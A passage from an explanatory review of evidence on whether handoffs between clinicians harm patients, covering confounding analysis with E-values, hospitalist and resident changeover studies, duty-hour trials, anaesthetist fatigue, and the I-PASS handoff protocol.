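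Suppose lost information harms five patients in every thousand handoffs, and 13.3% of patients would have one of the complications in the composite anyway. The rate with a handoff is then 13.8%. Researchers would need about 74,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even with no confounding. If they could count only the kind of event that lost information causes, and its rate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, they would need about 2,200 operations per group. A broad composite makes an effect easier to detect only when the handoff affects many of the events in it. Accident investigations can trace one lost fact from worker to worker, but they cannot show how often handoffs cause harm.

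The incoming worker may also recover the missing facts before their absence does any harm. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues suggest that reading the electronic medical record, often the most common thing an incoming clinician does, makes up for omissions about drugs and past illnesses. The omission then adds a few minutes of work, which studies of deaths and complications will not detect.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

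Researchers cannot correct for a factor they did not measure, but they can calculate how strong its effects would have to be to explain their result. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) proposed the E-value for this purpose. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need to have with both the treatment (here, the handoff) and the outcome, after correcting for the measured factors, to explain the whole association.

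Suppose the hidden factor is unexpected trouble during the operation. Two numbers describe its strength:

- RR_EU is the largest ratio by which any level of the factor is more common with a handoff than without.
- RR_UD is the largest ratio by which the risk of harm differs between any two levels of the factor, among patients who are alike in whether they had a handoff and in the measured factors.

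The most that the hidden factor can inflate a risk ratio is

B = (RR_UD × RR_EU) / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) introduced this bound, which holds for a hidden factor with any number of levels. If trouble is twice as common in operations with a handoff and doubles the risk of harm, B is about 1.33. The adjusted risk ratio in the Ontario study was 1.23, so trouble linked that strongly to both handoffs and harm could account for the whole increase in risk.

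To find the E-value, we give both ratios the same value, E, and ask when B equals the observed risk ratio, RR. This gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and the solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For Ontario, the E-value is 1.23 + √(1.23 × 0.23), or about 1.76. To explain the whole association, a hidden factor would need to be 1.76 times as common with a handover and to multiply the risk of harm by 1.76, after the corrections for factors such as age, illness, and the length, urgency and type of surgery. If it were only 1.5 times as common, it would need to multiply the risk by about 2.3. VanderWeele and Ding recommend doing the same calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, which was 1.16 in Ontario and gives an E-value of 1.59.

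A confounding factor as strong as the E-value could explain the result but might not, because a rare factor has less influence than the formula allows. For example, if unexpected trouble occurred in 20% of operations with a handover and 5% of those without one, it would have to multiply the risk of harm by about 2.7 to produce the risk ratio of 1.23 found in Ontario.

It is harder to decide whether such a factor is plausible. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, give no cut-off for a large or small E-value. They advise researchers to name the likely hidden factor and compare its required strength with that of the factors they measured. In the Ontario study, adjusting for all the measured factors reduced the risk ratio from 1.48 to 1.23, so they had inflated it by a factor of 1.20. To explain the rest, hidden factors would have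 to inflate it by a further factor of 1.23, slightly more than all the measured factors together, which included the length and urgency of the operation and the patient's illnesses. The Ontario result is therefore less fragile than its E-value of 1.76 suggests. But trouble during the operation differs from an ordinary risk factor, because a serious bleed is itself one of the complications counted in the outcome.

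The table applies the formula to other studies of anaesthesia. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that odds ratios and hazard ratios can replace risk ratios when fewer than 15% of patients have the outcome. These studies meet that condition, though the Emory figure is only just below 15%.

| Study and outcome | Estimate | Lower limit | E-value for the estimate | E-value for the limit |
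|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saager (Cleveland), death or major complication | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| O’Reilly-Shah and colleagues, complication or readmission | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Sun, death within 30 days, weighted | 1.89 | 1.41 | 3.19 | 2.17 |
| Sun, death within 30 days, regression | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.37 | 1.81 |

The Cleveland study has a very narrow interval, yet a fairly weak hidden factor could account for its result. Sun's results look harder to explain this way, but two ways of correcting for mostly the same factors gave very different E-values, and the E-value does not show which correction was better. VanderWeele and Ding point out that the E-value also does not cover errors in the data or in the selection of patients.

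### Fairer comparisons

Hospitals and doctors differ in how often they hand over. In Ontario, teaching hospitals carried out 71% of the operations with a handover but only 48% of those without one. Instead of adjusting for such differences, researchers can compare a worker with himself. Suppose an anaesthetist finishes at three on Tuesdays and at seven on Thursdays, so he is more likely to hand over on a Tuesday. Comparing his Tuesday patients with his Thursday patients removes the effects of his skill, training and hospital, which are the same on both days. It doesn't remove differences between the operations, such as when the surgeon books all the long ones for Thursday.

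A natural experiment compares patients whose chance of a handoff depends on something outside their doctors' control, such as the calendar. *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) studied older Americans treated by hospitalists, doctors who look after general medical patients in hospital. Hospitalists usually work several days in a row and then pass their remaining patients to a colleague. The study compared 366,287 patients admitted one or two days before a doctor's last working day, who were likely to be handed off, with 231,001 admitted six or seven days before it, who were less likely to be. The groups had similar illnesses, averaging 6.7 and 6.9 chronic conditions, which suggests that the calendar sorted them almost at random. After adjustment, 10.6% of each group died within 30 days of leaving hospital.

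This design is weak because the date of admission predicts a handoff only loosely. Farid and colleagues could not see handoffs in their billing data, but patients admitted near the end of a doctor's block were 64% more likely to have had two hospitalists. If the true handoff rates were, say, 25% and 41%, only 16 extra patients in every hundred had a handoff, and one extra death per hundred handoffs would appear as 0.16 extra deaths per hundred patients. The upper end of their interval was 0.12, so the result is still compatible with about three extra deaths per 400 handoffs. Doctors at the end of a block may also be tired, which could look like an effect of the handoff, so the researchers tested a correction for the number of days each doctor had already worked.

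Randomisation, as in the HandiCAP trial, is better than either method at separating the effect of handoffs from the effect of the kind of patient who has them, but such trials are hard to organise. According to the summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials, HandiCAP was planned for three hospitals, but the third hospital's ethics committee did not approve it, and the trial ended up needing 12. Randomisation also does not solve the problem of crude outcomes. HandiCAP's confidence interval included up to 19 extra patients harmed per thousand, nearly four times the five per thousand in the calculation above.

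A trial also provides evidence only about the conditions it covered. HandiCAP covered only daytime surgery, so it cannot show whether handoffs are safe at night, when there may be fewer people to ask.

The harm a trial measures also depends on what information remains when the outgoing worker leaves. If anaesthetists in both groups can read the same charts and monitors, the trial measures the effect of changing the anaesthetist while keeping the records. It might find no harm because the records contain everything important, yet the same handoff could be dangerous in a hospital with poor records. To measure the value of the information, researchers have to vary what the incoming worker receives, as they do in studies of structured protocols such as I-PASS.

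## Do hospital patients fare worse when their doctor changes during the stay?

A patient with pneumonia may spend five days in hospital, so several doctors share the care. One of them, the attending physician, has overall responsibility. On general medical wards in the United States, the attending is now usually a hospitalist. In teaching hospitals, residents work under the attending and change wards on a separate schedule, typically every two to four weeks.

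Hospitalists commonly work seven days and then take seven off. *Work Schedules of Hospitalists and Continuity of Care During Hospital Stays* (Goodwin, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) mentions another pattern, 12 hours on and 36 hours off, under which a patient would see several doctors in a few days.

*The Effect of Hospitalist Discontinuity on Adverse Events* (O'Leary, Turner and colleagues, 2015) describes how doctors handed over patients at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. A night doctor covered the ward from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., handling emergencies and admitting new patients, and the day doctor returned in the morning. About half of the patients in the study arrived at night, but night doctors usually left a printed history for each new patient and gave no spoken report. At the block change, a new hospitalist took over completely. On the last afternoon of the week, the outgoing hospitalist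 telephoned the incoming one, usually with both looking at the electronic record, and they followed no set format. A night doctor needs to know what might go wrong before morning, while the doctor who takes over the block also has to decide whether the diagnosis is right and when the patient can go home.

Fewer patients go through a block change when blocks are longer. If patients arrive evenly through a block of B days and stay for L days, the chance that the block ends during their stay is (L − 1)/B, provided L − 1 is at most B. A four-day stay therefore has a 43% chance of including a change with seven-day blocks and a 21% chance with 14-day blocks.

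### Counting the doctors

*The Impact of Fragmentation of Hospitalist Care on Length of Stay* (Epstein, Juarez and colleagues, 2010) measured fragmentation as the percentage of visits made by anyone other than the patient's main hospitalist. If one doctor makes three of five daily visits and a colleague makes the other two, fragmentation is 40%. The study covered 10,977 patients with pneumonia or heart failure at 223 hospitals, all under the care of one large hospitalist company, which paid for the study. For every ten percentage points of fragmentation, pneumonia patients stayed 0.39 days longer and heart failure patients 0.30 days longer, after adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses.

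Epstein and colleagues chose a percentage because a count of doctors or handoffs rises with every extra day in hospital, but the percentage rises too. If all hospitalists work seven-day blocks and changing doctors has no effect on patients, other doctors will still make an average of 10% of the visits in a three-day stay and 24% in a seven-day stay, because the longer stay is more likely to cross the end of a block. Epstein and colleagues name the direction of cause and effect as their largest potential limitation.

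O'Leary and colleagues measured harm rather than length of stay. They searched the electronic records of 474 stays for warning signs, such as an abnormal blood test or a dose of an antidote, and two doctors independently judged whether medical care had injured the patient. They found 55 injuries in 47 patients, and drugs caused more than half of the injuries. Each additional hospitalist was associated with 75% higher odds of an injury. After the researchers corrected for length of stay and other factors, the increase was between 14% and 38%, depending on the model, and could have been due to chance. The 38% figure came from a model that sorted stays into four broad groups by length, which probably didn't fully correct for length of stay. When the researchers used the main doctor's share of the notes instead of the number of hospitalists, they found almost no link with injuries even before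 correction.

The study was small. In the first corrected model, the interval ran from 22% lower odds of injury per extra doctor to 72% higher, so the data are consistent with a serious effect in either direction. Causation may also run the other way, since a patient who falls and breaks a hip will stay longer and meet more doctors.

Farid and colleagues used age, diagnosis and existing illnesses to predict the share of patients who would die within 30 days of discharge. The predicted share was 11.6% for patients with two hospitalists and 9.9% for patients with one. A study that only compares death rates by number of doctors would therefore include a gap of 1.7 percentage points that the handoff did not cause.

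### Comparing doctors' schedules

Goodwin, Li and Kuo (2020), in *Association of the Work Schedules of Hospitalists With Patient Outcomes of Hospitalization*, avoided most of this problem by examining doctors' work schedules instead of patients' stays. They used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, for 114,777 stays of three to six days at 229 Texas hospitals. For each hospitalist, they calculated the percentage of working days that fell in a run of at least seven consecutive working days. They averaged this figure over the doctors who treated each patient and compared patients within the same hospital. A long stay cannot change a doctor's schedule for the year, and patients' characteristics explained only 0.02% of the variation in whether they got doctors who worked long runs.

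The table divides the stays into quarters. Doctors worked 0 to 30% of their days in long runs in the lowest quarter and 67 to 100% in the highest.

| | Lowest continuity | Second | Third | Highest continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalists seen in a four-day stay | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| Hospitalists seen in a six-day stay | 2.11 | 2.10 | 1.97 | 1.64 |
| Died within 30 days of discharge | 7.23% | 6.85% | 6.63% | 6.47% |
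| Adjusted odds of death, compared with the lowest | 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The 95% interval for the last figure is 0.81 to 0.95, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Goodwin and colleagues read the result as a sign that continuity may protect patients.

Goodwin and colleagues' figures make it doubtful that the number of doctors explains the fall in the odds of death. Patients in the lowest two quarters saw the same number of hospitalists, yet two-thirds of the fall came between those quarters. The number of doctors dropped sharply only in the highest quarter, where the odds barely moved. This is not conclusive, because a count of doctors misses some handoffs. Two doctors who alternate daily make three handoffs in a four-day stay but still count as two doctors, and the lowest quarter may have had more such handoffs. Doctors who work scattered days may also differ in other ways. For example,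 some may be filling gaps in the rota at a hospital they don't know well. Goodwin and colleagues checked that the result did not depend on how many days a year a doctor worked, but they do not report correcting for experience.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Between the lowest and highest quarters, deaths fell by 0.76 percentage points, while the number of doctors in a typical four-day stay fell by 0.37. If fewer handoffs were the whole explanation, every hundred extra doctors would mean about two more deaths. At the handoff rates assumed in the previous section, Farid's overall result allows for less than one death per hundred handoffs.

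### Using the calendar

Three large studies have used the date of a changeover, which, unlike a doctor's schedule, does not depend on who the doctor is. They succeeded to different degrees.

The study of Veterans Affairs hospitals in the previous section, *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016), covered 230,701 patients at ten hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *End-of-rotation transitions among care teams can increase risk of patient death*, patients counted as having a transition if they arrived before a rotation ended and died or went home within seven days after it. The intern (a first-year resident) changed for 25,938 patients, a more senior resident for 26,456 and both for 11,517. The comparison group was everyone else.

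Patients who recovered quickly mostly ended up in the comparison group. Denson and colleagues found more deaths after a transition when they included most patients, but not in an alternative analysis of a restricted group. The Hospitalist's summary of the study gives odds ratios for death of 1.10 at 30 days and 1.21 at 90 days. Bias from length of stay could easily produce estimates of that size, and the restricted analysis suggests that it accounts for a large part of them.

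The link between a change of doctor and deaths was stronger after new rules in 2011 limited duty hours. Possible reasons, according to the summary, are interns' inexperience and their many daily handoffs. Trials of shift length test the effect of shorter shifts more directly.

The Toronto study by Manzoor and colleagues avoids nearly all of the bias from length of stay. Within a week of a changeover Monday, 2.4% of patients died in hospital, against 2.5% after an ordinary Monday, and 5.5% of each group moved to intensive care. But new residents sent fewer patients home on their first day (10.9 per hundred patients, against 11.6 on an ordinary Monday), perhaps because they hesitated to discharge people they had just met. Manzoor and colleagues calculate that the extra 0.20 days in hospital per patient add up to about 500 bed-days a year at the four hospitals.

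In Toronto, attending physicians used to change on the same Monday as the residents. From July 2013 they changed on a Wednesday or Thursday instead, so that someone who knew the patients would be there when the residents left. Changeover lengthened the stay by about 5% before July 2013 and 2% after, but the difference could be due to chance. Manzoor and colleagues conclude that any benefit from separating the dates is probably small.

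Farid and colleagues found no overall difference in deaths, but they did find one among the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk. In that group, 27.8% of those who arrived late in a hospitalist's block died, against 26.8% of those who arrived early (a difference of 0.95 points, interval 0.51 to 1.40). The gap was similar in hospitals with and without trainees, and it changed little after correcting for how many days the doctor had already worked. This is the best evidence that a block change can increase deaths among very sick patients.

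One reason to be careful with this result is the size of the effect it implies. If arriving late led to 16 extra handoffs per hundred patients, as assumed earlier, a gap of 0.95 percentage points means about six extra deaths for every hundred extra handoffs. That is a lot of harm to attribute to a phone call between two qualified doctors who can both read the record.

The other reason is the death rate among the middle half of patients, found by subtracting the highest-risk and lowest-risk quarters from the total. Before any adjustment, 6.4% of them died if they arrived late in the block and 7.2% if they arrived early. A new doctor may help moderately ill patients and harm very ill ones. But it is at least as likely that hospitals gave slightly healthier patients to doctors near the end of their week, which Farid and colleagues consider possible, or that some of the differences between groups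 are chance. They call the finding exploratory and want others to confirm it.

### Intensive care and the emergency department

*Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no clear link between deaths and the number of handovers a unit held each day (odds ratio 1.03 per extra handover, interval 0.94 to 1.12), although harm should show up in intensive care if the sickest patients are most at risk. Units where the same intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) covered several days in a row had slightly more deaths than units where intensivists covered single or partial days (odds ratio 1.11, interval 0.99 to 1.24), but this difference could also be chance.

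The study compares whole units, which differ in much besides their rotas, so its comparisons can mislead. In another of its results, the odds of death were about 30% higher in units where intensivists took part in weekday handovers than in units where they did not. It seems unlikely that having a senior doctor present caused the extra deaths. Units with more difficult patients may be more likely to require intensivists to attend.

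In France, intensive care residents change hospital posts every six months. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* found that the first month of a rotation had no significant effect on overall deaths, length of stay or time on a ventilator, but deaths rose among less severely ill patients. This is the reverse of Farid's pattern, although results over a month reflect the new residents' inexperience much more than the briefing they received on day one.

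Emergency doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift rather than a block. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* compared outcomes for 21,136 patients. In one analysis, the researchers defined a handoff by the scheduled time of the shift change, which doctors cannot adjust to suit a patient. With a handoff, deaths in hospital were 5% higher (interval from 8% lower to 20% higher) and hospital stays were 3% longer, but both differences could be chance.

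### Does continuity protect, or does a new doctor correct the plan?

The case for continuity, as Goodwin and colleagues argue, is that doctors are unlikely to write down or pass on everything a patient and his family tell them. A family may also be less willing to discuss dying, or a move to a nursing home, with a doctor they met that morning. If so, continuity is more likely to affect where patients go after discharge than whether they die. In Texas, 46.5% of patients in the highest quarter for continuity went straight home, against 44% in the lowest. Medicare also spent $223 less per patient in the following month (interval $7 to $441), a saving of just under 3%, mostly on nursing facilities and further hospital stays.

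A change of doctor may also help, because the new doctor is not committed to the first diagnosis. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that this "second look" may prevent missed diagnoses and cancel out the harm from lost information. *The Impact of Hospitalist Discontinuity on Hospital Cost, Readmissions, and Patient Satisfaction* (Turner, Hansen and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study by the same group, linked less continuity to modestly higher hospital costs and a trend toward fewer readmissions. A doctor who starts again from the evidence would probably order more tests and might also send patients home with a better plan. But a trend in one hospital is weak evidence that new doctors catch missed diagnoses.

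Other studies' results on readmissions are inconclusive. Goodwin and colleagues found a 6% lower readmission rate with more continuity after adjustment, but the unadjusted rates were almost identical (16.6% in both the highest and lowest quarters for continuity). Denson and colleagues found no significant difference in readmissions at 30 or 90 days.

Both accounts can be true, because all these studies measure only the net effect of changing doctors. A hospital where new doctors catch ten errors and introduce ten others will look the same as one where the change has no effect. But the first hospital could gain a good deal from better briefings, so the two need different remedies.

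The studies agree most that a change of doctor seems to keep patients in hospital slightly longer, by hours rather than the day or more that Epstein's figures imply for a patient who sees a second doctor for two days out of five. The evidence on deaths is weaker, and the studies that best account for length of stay find no overall increase. Farid and colleagues suggest assigning the sickest patients to hospitalists at the start of a block, a simple precaution that would spare those patients a change of doctor whether or not the change turns out to be dangerous.

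## Is one tired worker better than two rested ones?

A hospital can avoid a handoff between doctors only by keeping the first doctor at work longer. After 24 hours awake, she knows the patient well but may misread a dose, while her rested replacement knows only what is in the briefing and the records. To find out whether a handoff is worthwhile, researchers have to compare the harm from lost continuity with the errors a tired worker makes by staying.

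Most of the evidence comes from American residents, because the rules on their hours have changed several times. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, describe how the council that accredits residency programmes capped shifts at 24 hours in 2003, with up to six more for certain duties. It cut the limit for first-year residents to 16 hours in 2011, but went back to 24 to 28 hours in 2017, partly because of evidence that the shorter limit disrupted teams and increased handoffs.

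### Counting errors in intensive care

*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the second of two randomised trials by overlapping teams. The first, published in 2004, took place in intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The same interns worked two schedules, one with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more and one that rotated them through day and night shifts of no more than 16 hours. They made 36% more serious errors on the long schedule, counting errors that harmed a patient or could easily have done so. The short schedule involved more handoffs, so in that hospital the benefit of rest outweighed any harm from the extra handoffs.

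Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports the 2004 result as 36% fewer errors on the short schedule, but the trial found 36% more errors on the long schedule, which means about 26% fewer on the short one. According to *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, the trial was too small to show whether long shifts injured more patients, although the results leaned toward more injuries.

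The second trial, ROSTERS, ran from 2013 to 2017 in six American intensive care units for children. Each unit used one schedule for a year and the other for the next, in random order. Investigators collected data in the last eight months of each year, after four months for settling in. On the long schedule, every third or fourth shift lasted 24 hours or more. On the short one, a resident typically worked a night, had about 24 hours off, and then worked two or three days. Doctors followed the residents around the clock to record suspected errors, nurses searched the patients' charts, and two other doctors, who did not know which schedule was in use, classified each incident.

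| | Long schedule | Short schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under four hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by other staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 52.5 | 84.2 |

The residents slept more and did better on tests of alertness, yet they made more serious errors. After adjustment for the unit and the period, the increase was 53% (interval 37% to 72%). The error rate for everyone else, calculated in the last row of the table as the whole unit's rate minus the residents' rate, rose by 60%, although the trial changed only the residents' schedule. Overstretched residents may have left more work to the nurses and senior doctors, or the observers, who knew which schedule was in force, may have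 looked harder for errors during the short schedule.

The results also varied between units. Residents' errors rose at three of them, by factors of 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90, stayed about the same at two, and fell by three-quarters at the sixth. The same kind of schedule change seems unlikely to have caused all of these results. Other things probably changed at some units between the two years, or observers counted differently. Landrigan and colleagues accept that data collection may have varied but think this is unlikely to explain their main findings.

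Landrigan and colleagues doubt that extra handoffs explain the result, because the number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six units, whereas errors rose at only three. They also compared the units' handoff procedures and did not find that units with better ones escaped the harm. The long schedule already had many handoffs, since the day residents passed their patients every evening to the colleague who was staying overnight. If four residents had eight patients each and one of them stayed, 24 of the 32 patients would change doctors on the long schedule and all 32 would on the short one. The night doctor on the short schedule also knew less about the patients, because she had not spent the day in the unit.

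The ROSTERS investigators think workload is a likelier explanation. In 2004 they had put four residents on the short schedule for every three on the long one, to keep the number of patients per doctor constant. In ROSTERS they left staffing to each unit, and the number of patients per resident rose by 31%. The three units with the most patients per resident at the start got worse on the short schedule, and the unit with the fewest improved. Other research suggests that safety in intensive care may decline when a doctor has more than seven patients a day, and the average in ROSTERS rose from just below seven to well above it.

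The results varied widely depending on how the analysts corrected for workload. When they treated the number of patients per resident as a continuous quantity, the short schedule appeared to cut errors by 46% (relative risk 0.54, interval 0.35 to 0.85). When they sorted the same numbers into quarters, the relative risk was 0.74, and with thirds it was 1.32, which means more errors on the short schedule. The results probably varied this much because the analysts calculated workload as one average for each unit on each schedule. That gave them twelve averages, which is very few for separating the effects of the schedule, the workload and the unit itself.

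The short schedule caused the heavier workload, just as a slow handoff can lengthen an operation. Even a stable correction for workload would therefore have estimated the effect of short shifts only in a hospital that hires enough doctors to cover the gaps. A hospital that can't afford extra doctors should pay more attention to the uncorrected result.

### Changing the rules and leaving the schedule to the hospital

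Two larger trials randomly assigned duty-hour rules to residency programmes but did not fix how many hours anyone actually worked. In the 2014–2015 academic year, the FIRST trial assigned 117 general surgery programmes either to the standard rules or to flexible ones, under which first-year residents could work more than 16 hours at a stretch. The programmes had 151 affiliated hospitals, according to AMA Wire's *Findings on flexible duty hours for medical residents*, and the trial included 138,691 patients, according to HealthDay (2016).

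Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*, found that patients' outcomes under flexible duty-hour rules were "noninferior", meaning that any disadvantage was smaller than a margin set in advance. Residents under flexible rules were less likely to say that the rules harmed patient safety and continuity of care, and more likely to say that they harmed their personal lives. These were opinions, and the residents knew which rules they were working under.

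The iCOMPARE trial did much the same in 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–2016. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) compares the 2011 rules with rules that allowed interns longer shifts and less time off between them. The main measure was the change in each programme's 30-day death rate among Medicare patients from the previous year to the trial year, according to the trial's protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*. Using the change removes lasting differences between hospitals. AHRQ PSNet reports that the flexible rules were noninferior in both trials for deaths, readmissions and complications.

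iCOMPARE provides little evidence about tiredness, because the two groups of interns slept almost equally. They averaged 6.85 hours under the flexible rules and 7.03 under the standard ones, according to HealthDay (2019), a gap of 11 minutes. In ROSTERS the gap was over half an hour a day. Either way, the rules still limited interns to 80 hours a week, and a programme free to use longer shifts may have used them sparingly. FIRST has a related weakness. Landrigan and colleagues note that most first-year surgical residents spend only a minority of their time in the operating theatre, so changing their hours may do little to the outcome of an operation.

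Deaths and complications are also cruder measures than observed errors. AHRQ PSNet suggests that long shifts impair trainees, short ones burden the rest of the team, and a hospital with good supervision can catch many of the resulting mistakes. A resident might therefore make a third more errors without any change in the death rate. But according to *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a French document on staffing, a smaller intensive care trial comparing 12-, 16- and 24-hour shifts found no difference in adverse events or in continuity of care either.

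Observational studies are more favourable to short shifts. Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies, eight of them randomised, and found that limits of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of death within 30 days (interval 11% to 21%). Much of this difference may reflect general improvements in hospital care, since many of the studies compare patients before and after a change in the rules. When the reviewers left out studies that ran for more than five years, shorter shifts no longer showed a benefit outside surgery (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.96 to 1.05). They also used crude published counts and could not adjust for differences between patients. The two randomised trials in the analysis of deaths gave a risk ratio of 1.02 (1.00 to 1.05), which if anything suggests slightly more deaths with shorter shifts. Those trials deserve more weight than the 23 other studies in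 that analysis.

Long shifts put workers at risk as well as patients. Daitch and colleagues cite a study in which first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments after the 2011 limit. A hospital that judges its schedule only by patient outcomes will miss these harms to its staff.

### How two real effects can cancel

None of these trials measured the cost of a handoff. Each compared two ways of staffing a hospital, which differed in several respects at once:

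net change in errors = (extra handoffs × errors per handoff) + errors from heavier workload − errors avoided by rest

If long and short shifts produce about the same number of errors, the effects of rest, handoffs and extra work may all be small, or short shifts may prevent many errors through rest and cause about as many through handoffs and extra work. The second case is like that of wards where incoming doctors catch some errors and introduce others. A hospital has more to gain there, because it could improve its handoffs or hire another doctor and still keep the benefit of rest.

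A small model makes this clearer. Suppose that each handoff of a ward causes H errors on average, and that the hourly rate of errors from tiredness starts at zero and rises by k with every hour on duty. For a shift of T hours, the errors per hour of work are

H/T + kT/2

The total is lowest when T = √(2H/k), so a worker should stay longer when handoffs cause more errors and leave sooner when tiredness sets in fast. The table uses invented values, H = 0.19 and k = 0.001, and gives errors per 100 hours of work.

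| Shift | From handoffs | From tiredness | Total | Total if better briefings halve the handoff errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 16 hours | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 24 hours | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

A trial in this imaginary hospital would find no difference in total errors between 16-hour and 24-hour shifts, although the longer shift causes 50% more errors from tiredness and the shorter one 50% more from handoffs. With better briefings, the 16-hour shift would cause fewer errors than the 24-hour one, and the best shift length would fall from about 19 hours to about 14.

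The model's straight line for tiredness is too simple, because people are sleepier at four in the morning than at noon whatever time they started work. The model also leaves out workload, which seems to have mattered more than anything else in ROSTERS. To separate the terms, investigators would have to randomise shift length, staffing and handoff quality independently. Trials of briefing protocols such as I-PASS vary only the handoff and leave shift length unchanged.

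### Anaesthetists who work for sixteen hours

Limits on residents' hours do not apply to senior anaesthetists in the United States, and some work through the night after a full day. Dixit and colleagues (2026, JAMA Network Open) studied 1,648,720 operations between 2010 and 2020, involving 1,711 senior anaesthetists at 36 institutions. In 11,556 operations (0.7%), the anaesthetist had already worked for at least 16 hours without a break from theatre work when the case began. The researchers compared patients in these operations with the same anaesthetist's other patients and corrected for the hour at which the operation started. An 11 p.m. case at the end of a long day is therefore compared with 11 p.m. cases that began earlier in the anaesthetist's stretch of work.

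ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) reports that, after adjustment, 12.1% of patients whose anaesthetist had worked long hours died in hospital or had a major complication, against 12.0% of the others, a difference of 0.1 percentage points (interval −0.4 to 0.5). The adjusted death rates were 1.3% and 1.0%, a difference of 0.3 points (0.1 to 0.5). If tiredness caused that difference, it accounts for about 35 deaths among the 11,556 operations. Deaths can rise without much change in the combined rate because a patient who has a complication counts once, whether or not the patient later dies. But death was one of several secondary outcomes, and most of the others showed no significant difference.

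The gap in the composite did not grow with hours worked, as it should if tiredness were the only cause. It was 1.1 points (0.8 to 1.5) when the researchers counted any case begun after 12 hours of work, much smaller at 16 hours, and absent at 20. A finer breakdown did show a higher risk between 16 and 20 hours, so the evidence is mixed. Patients who reach theatre late in a long day may be sicker in ways the registry does not record. The researchers also worked out the hours from the times at which anaesthetists signed in to cases, which would miss other duties. *Assessment of Perioperative Outcomes Among Surgeons Who Operated the Night Before* found no significant link between a surgeon's night work and deaths or major complications the next day, in 498,234 daytime operations by 1,131 surgeons.

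Dixit's result concerns operations that began when the anaesthetist was already tired. Giving such a case to a rested colleague from the start involves no handoff during the operation, so it loses little or no continuity. The choice is harder for an anaesthetist who is halfway through a case in her sixteenth hour of work. The Cleveland study's estimate of 0.4 to 0.8 extra patients harmed per hundred handovers is larger than Dixit's main estimate for long hours, but neither estimate comes from people in her position, and HandiCAP found no harm from handovers in planned daytime surgery. On this evidence, a tired anaesthetist has good reason to decline the next operation if somebody rested is available, but no strong reason either to finish the current one or to hand it over.

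## How much of the loss can a structured protocol remove?

Better briefings could let hospitals give doctors more rest while losing less at each handoff. The strongest evidence on whether a structured protocol can achieve this is about I-PASS, which American and Canadian paediatricians developed for residents to use at shift changes.

### What each part of I-PASS is for

In an invented case, a seven-year-old boy has been in hospital with pneumonia for a day. At six in the evening the day doctor tells the night doctor that the boy in bed 12 has pneumonia, is stable and on antibiotics, has blood tests pending and should go home tomorrow. This is all true, but she doesn't mention that he came out in a rash after his first dose of penicillin, which is why he is on a less common drug, or that his potassium was low this morning and the repeat test is due at eight. The night doctor may switch him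 back to penicillin, and may never look for the potassium result.

The table shows the same handoff under I-PASS.

| Part | In the invented case | Loss it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | He is a "watcher": in no danger now, but he could get worse tonight | A word such as "stable" changing its meaning |
| Patient summary | Pneumonia, admitted yesterday, improving on a little oxygen; penicillin gave him a rash, so he is on another drug | Forgotten facts and missing reasons |
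| Action list | Read the potassium result at eight and change the drip if it is still low | A task that nobody owns |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If he needs more oxygen, X-ray his chest, because fluid may be collecting around the lung | Foresight that leaves with the day doctor |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the plan in his own words | Misunderstanding, and doubt about who is now responsible |

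The severity label works because everyone on the ward has learned the same short scale (stable, watcher, unstable). It also shows a night doctor with dozens of unfamiliar patients whom to visit first. The patient summary is the longest part. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* divides it into a summary statement, the events that led to admission, the hospital stay so far, the current assessment and the plan. The action list replaces notes like "bloods pending" with tasks that each have a time and a person responsible. The contingency plan records what the day doctor had time to think through, so the night doctor doesn't have to work it out again in the middle of the night.

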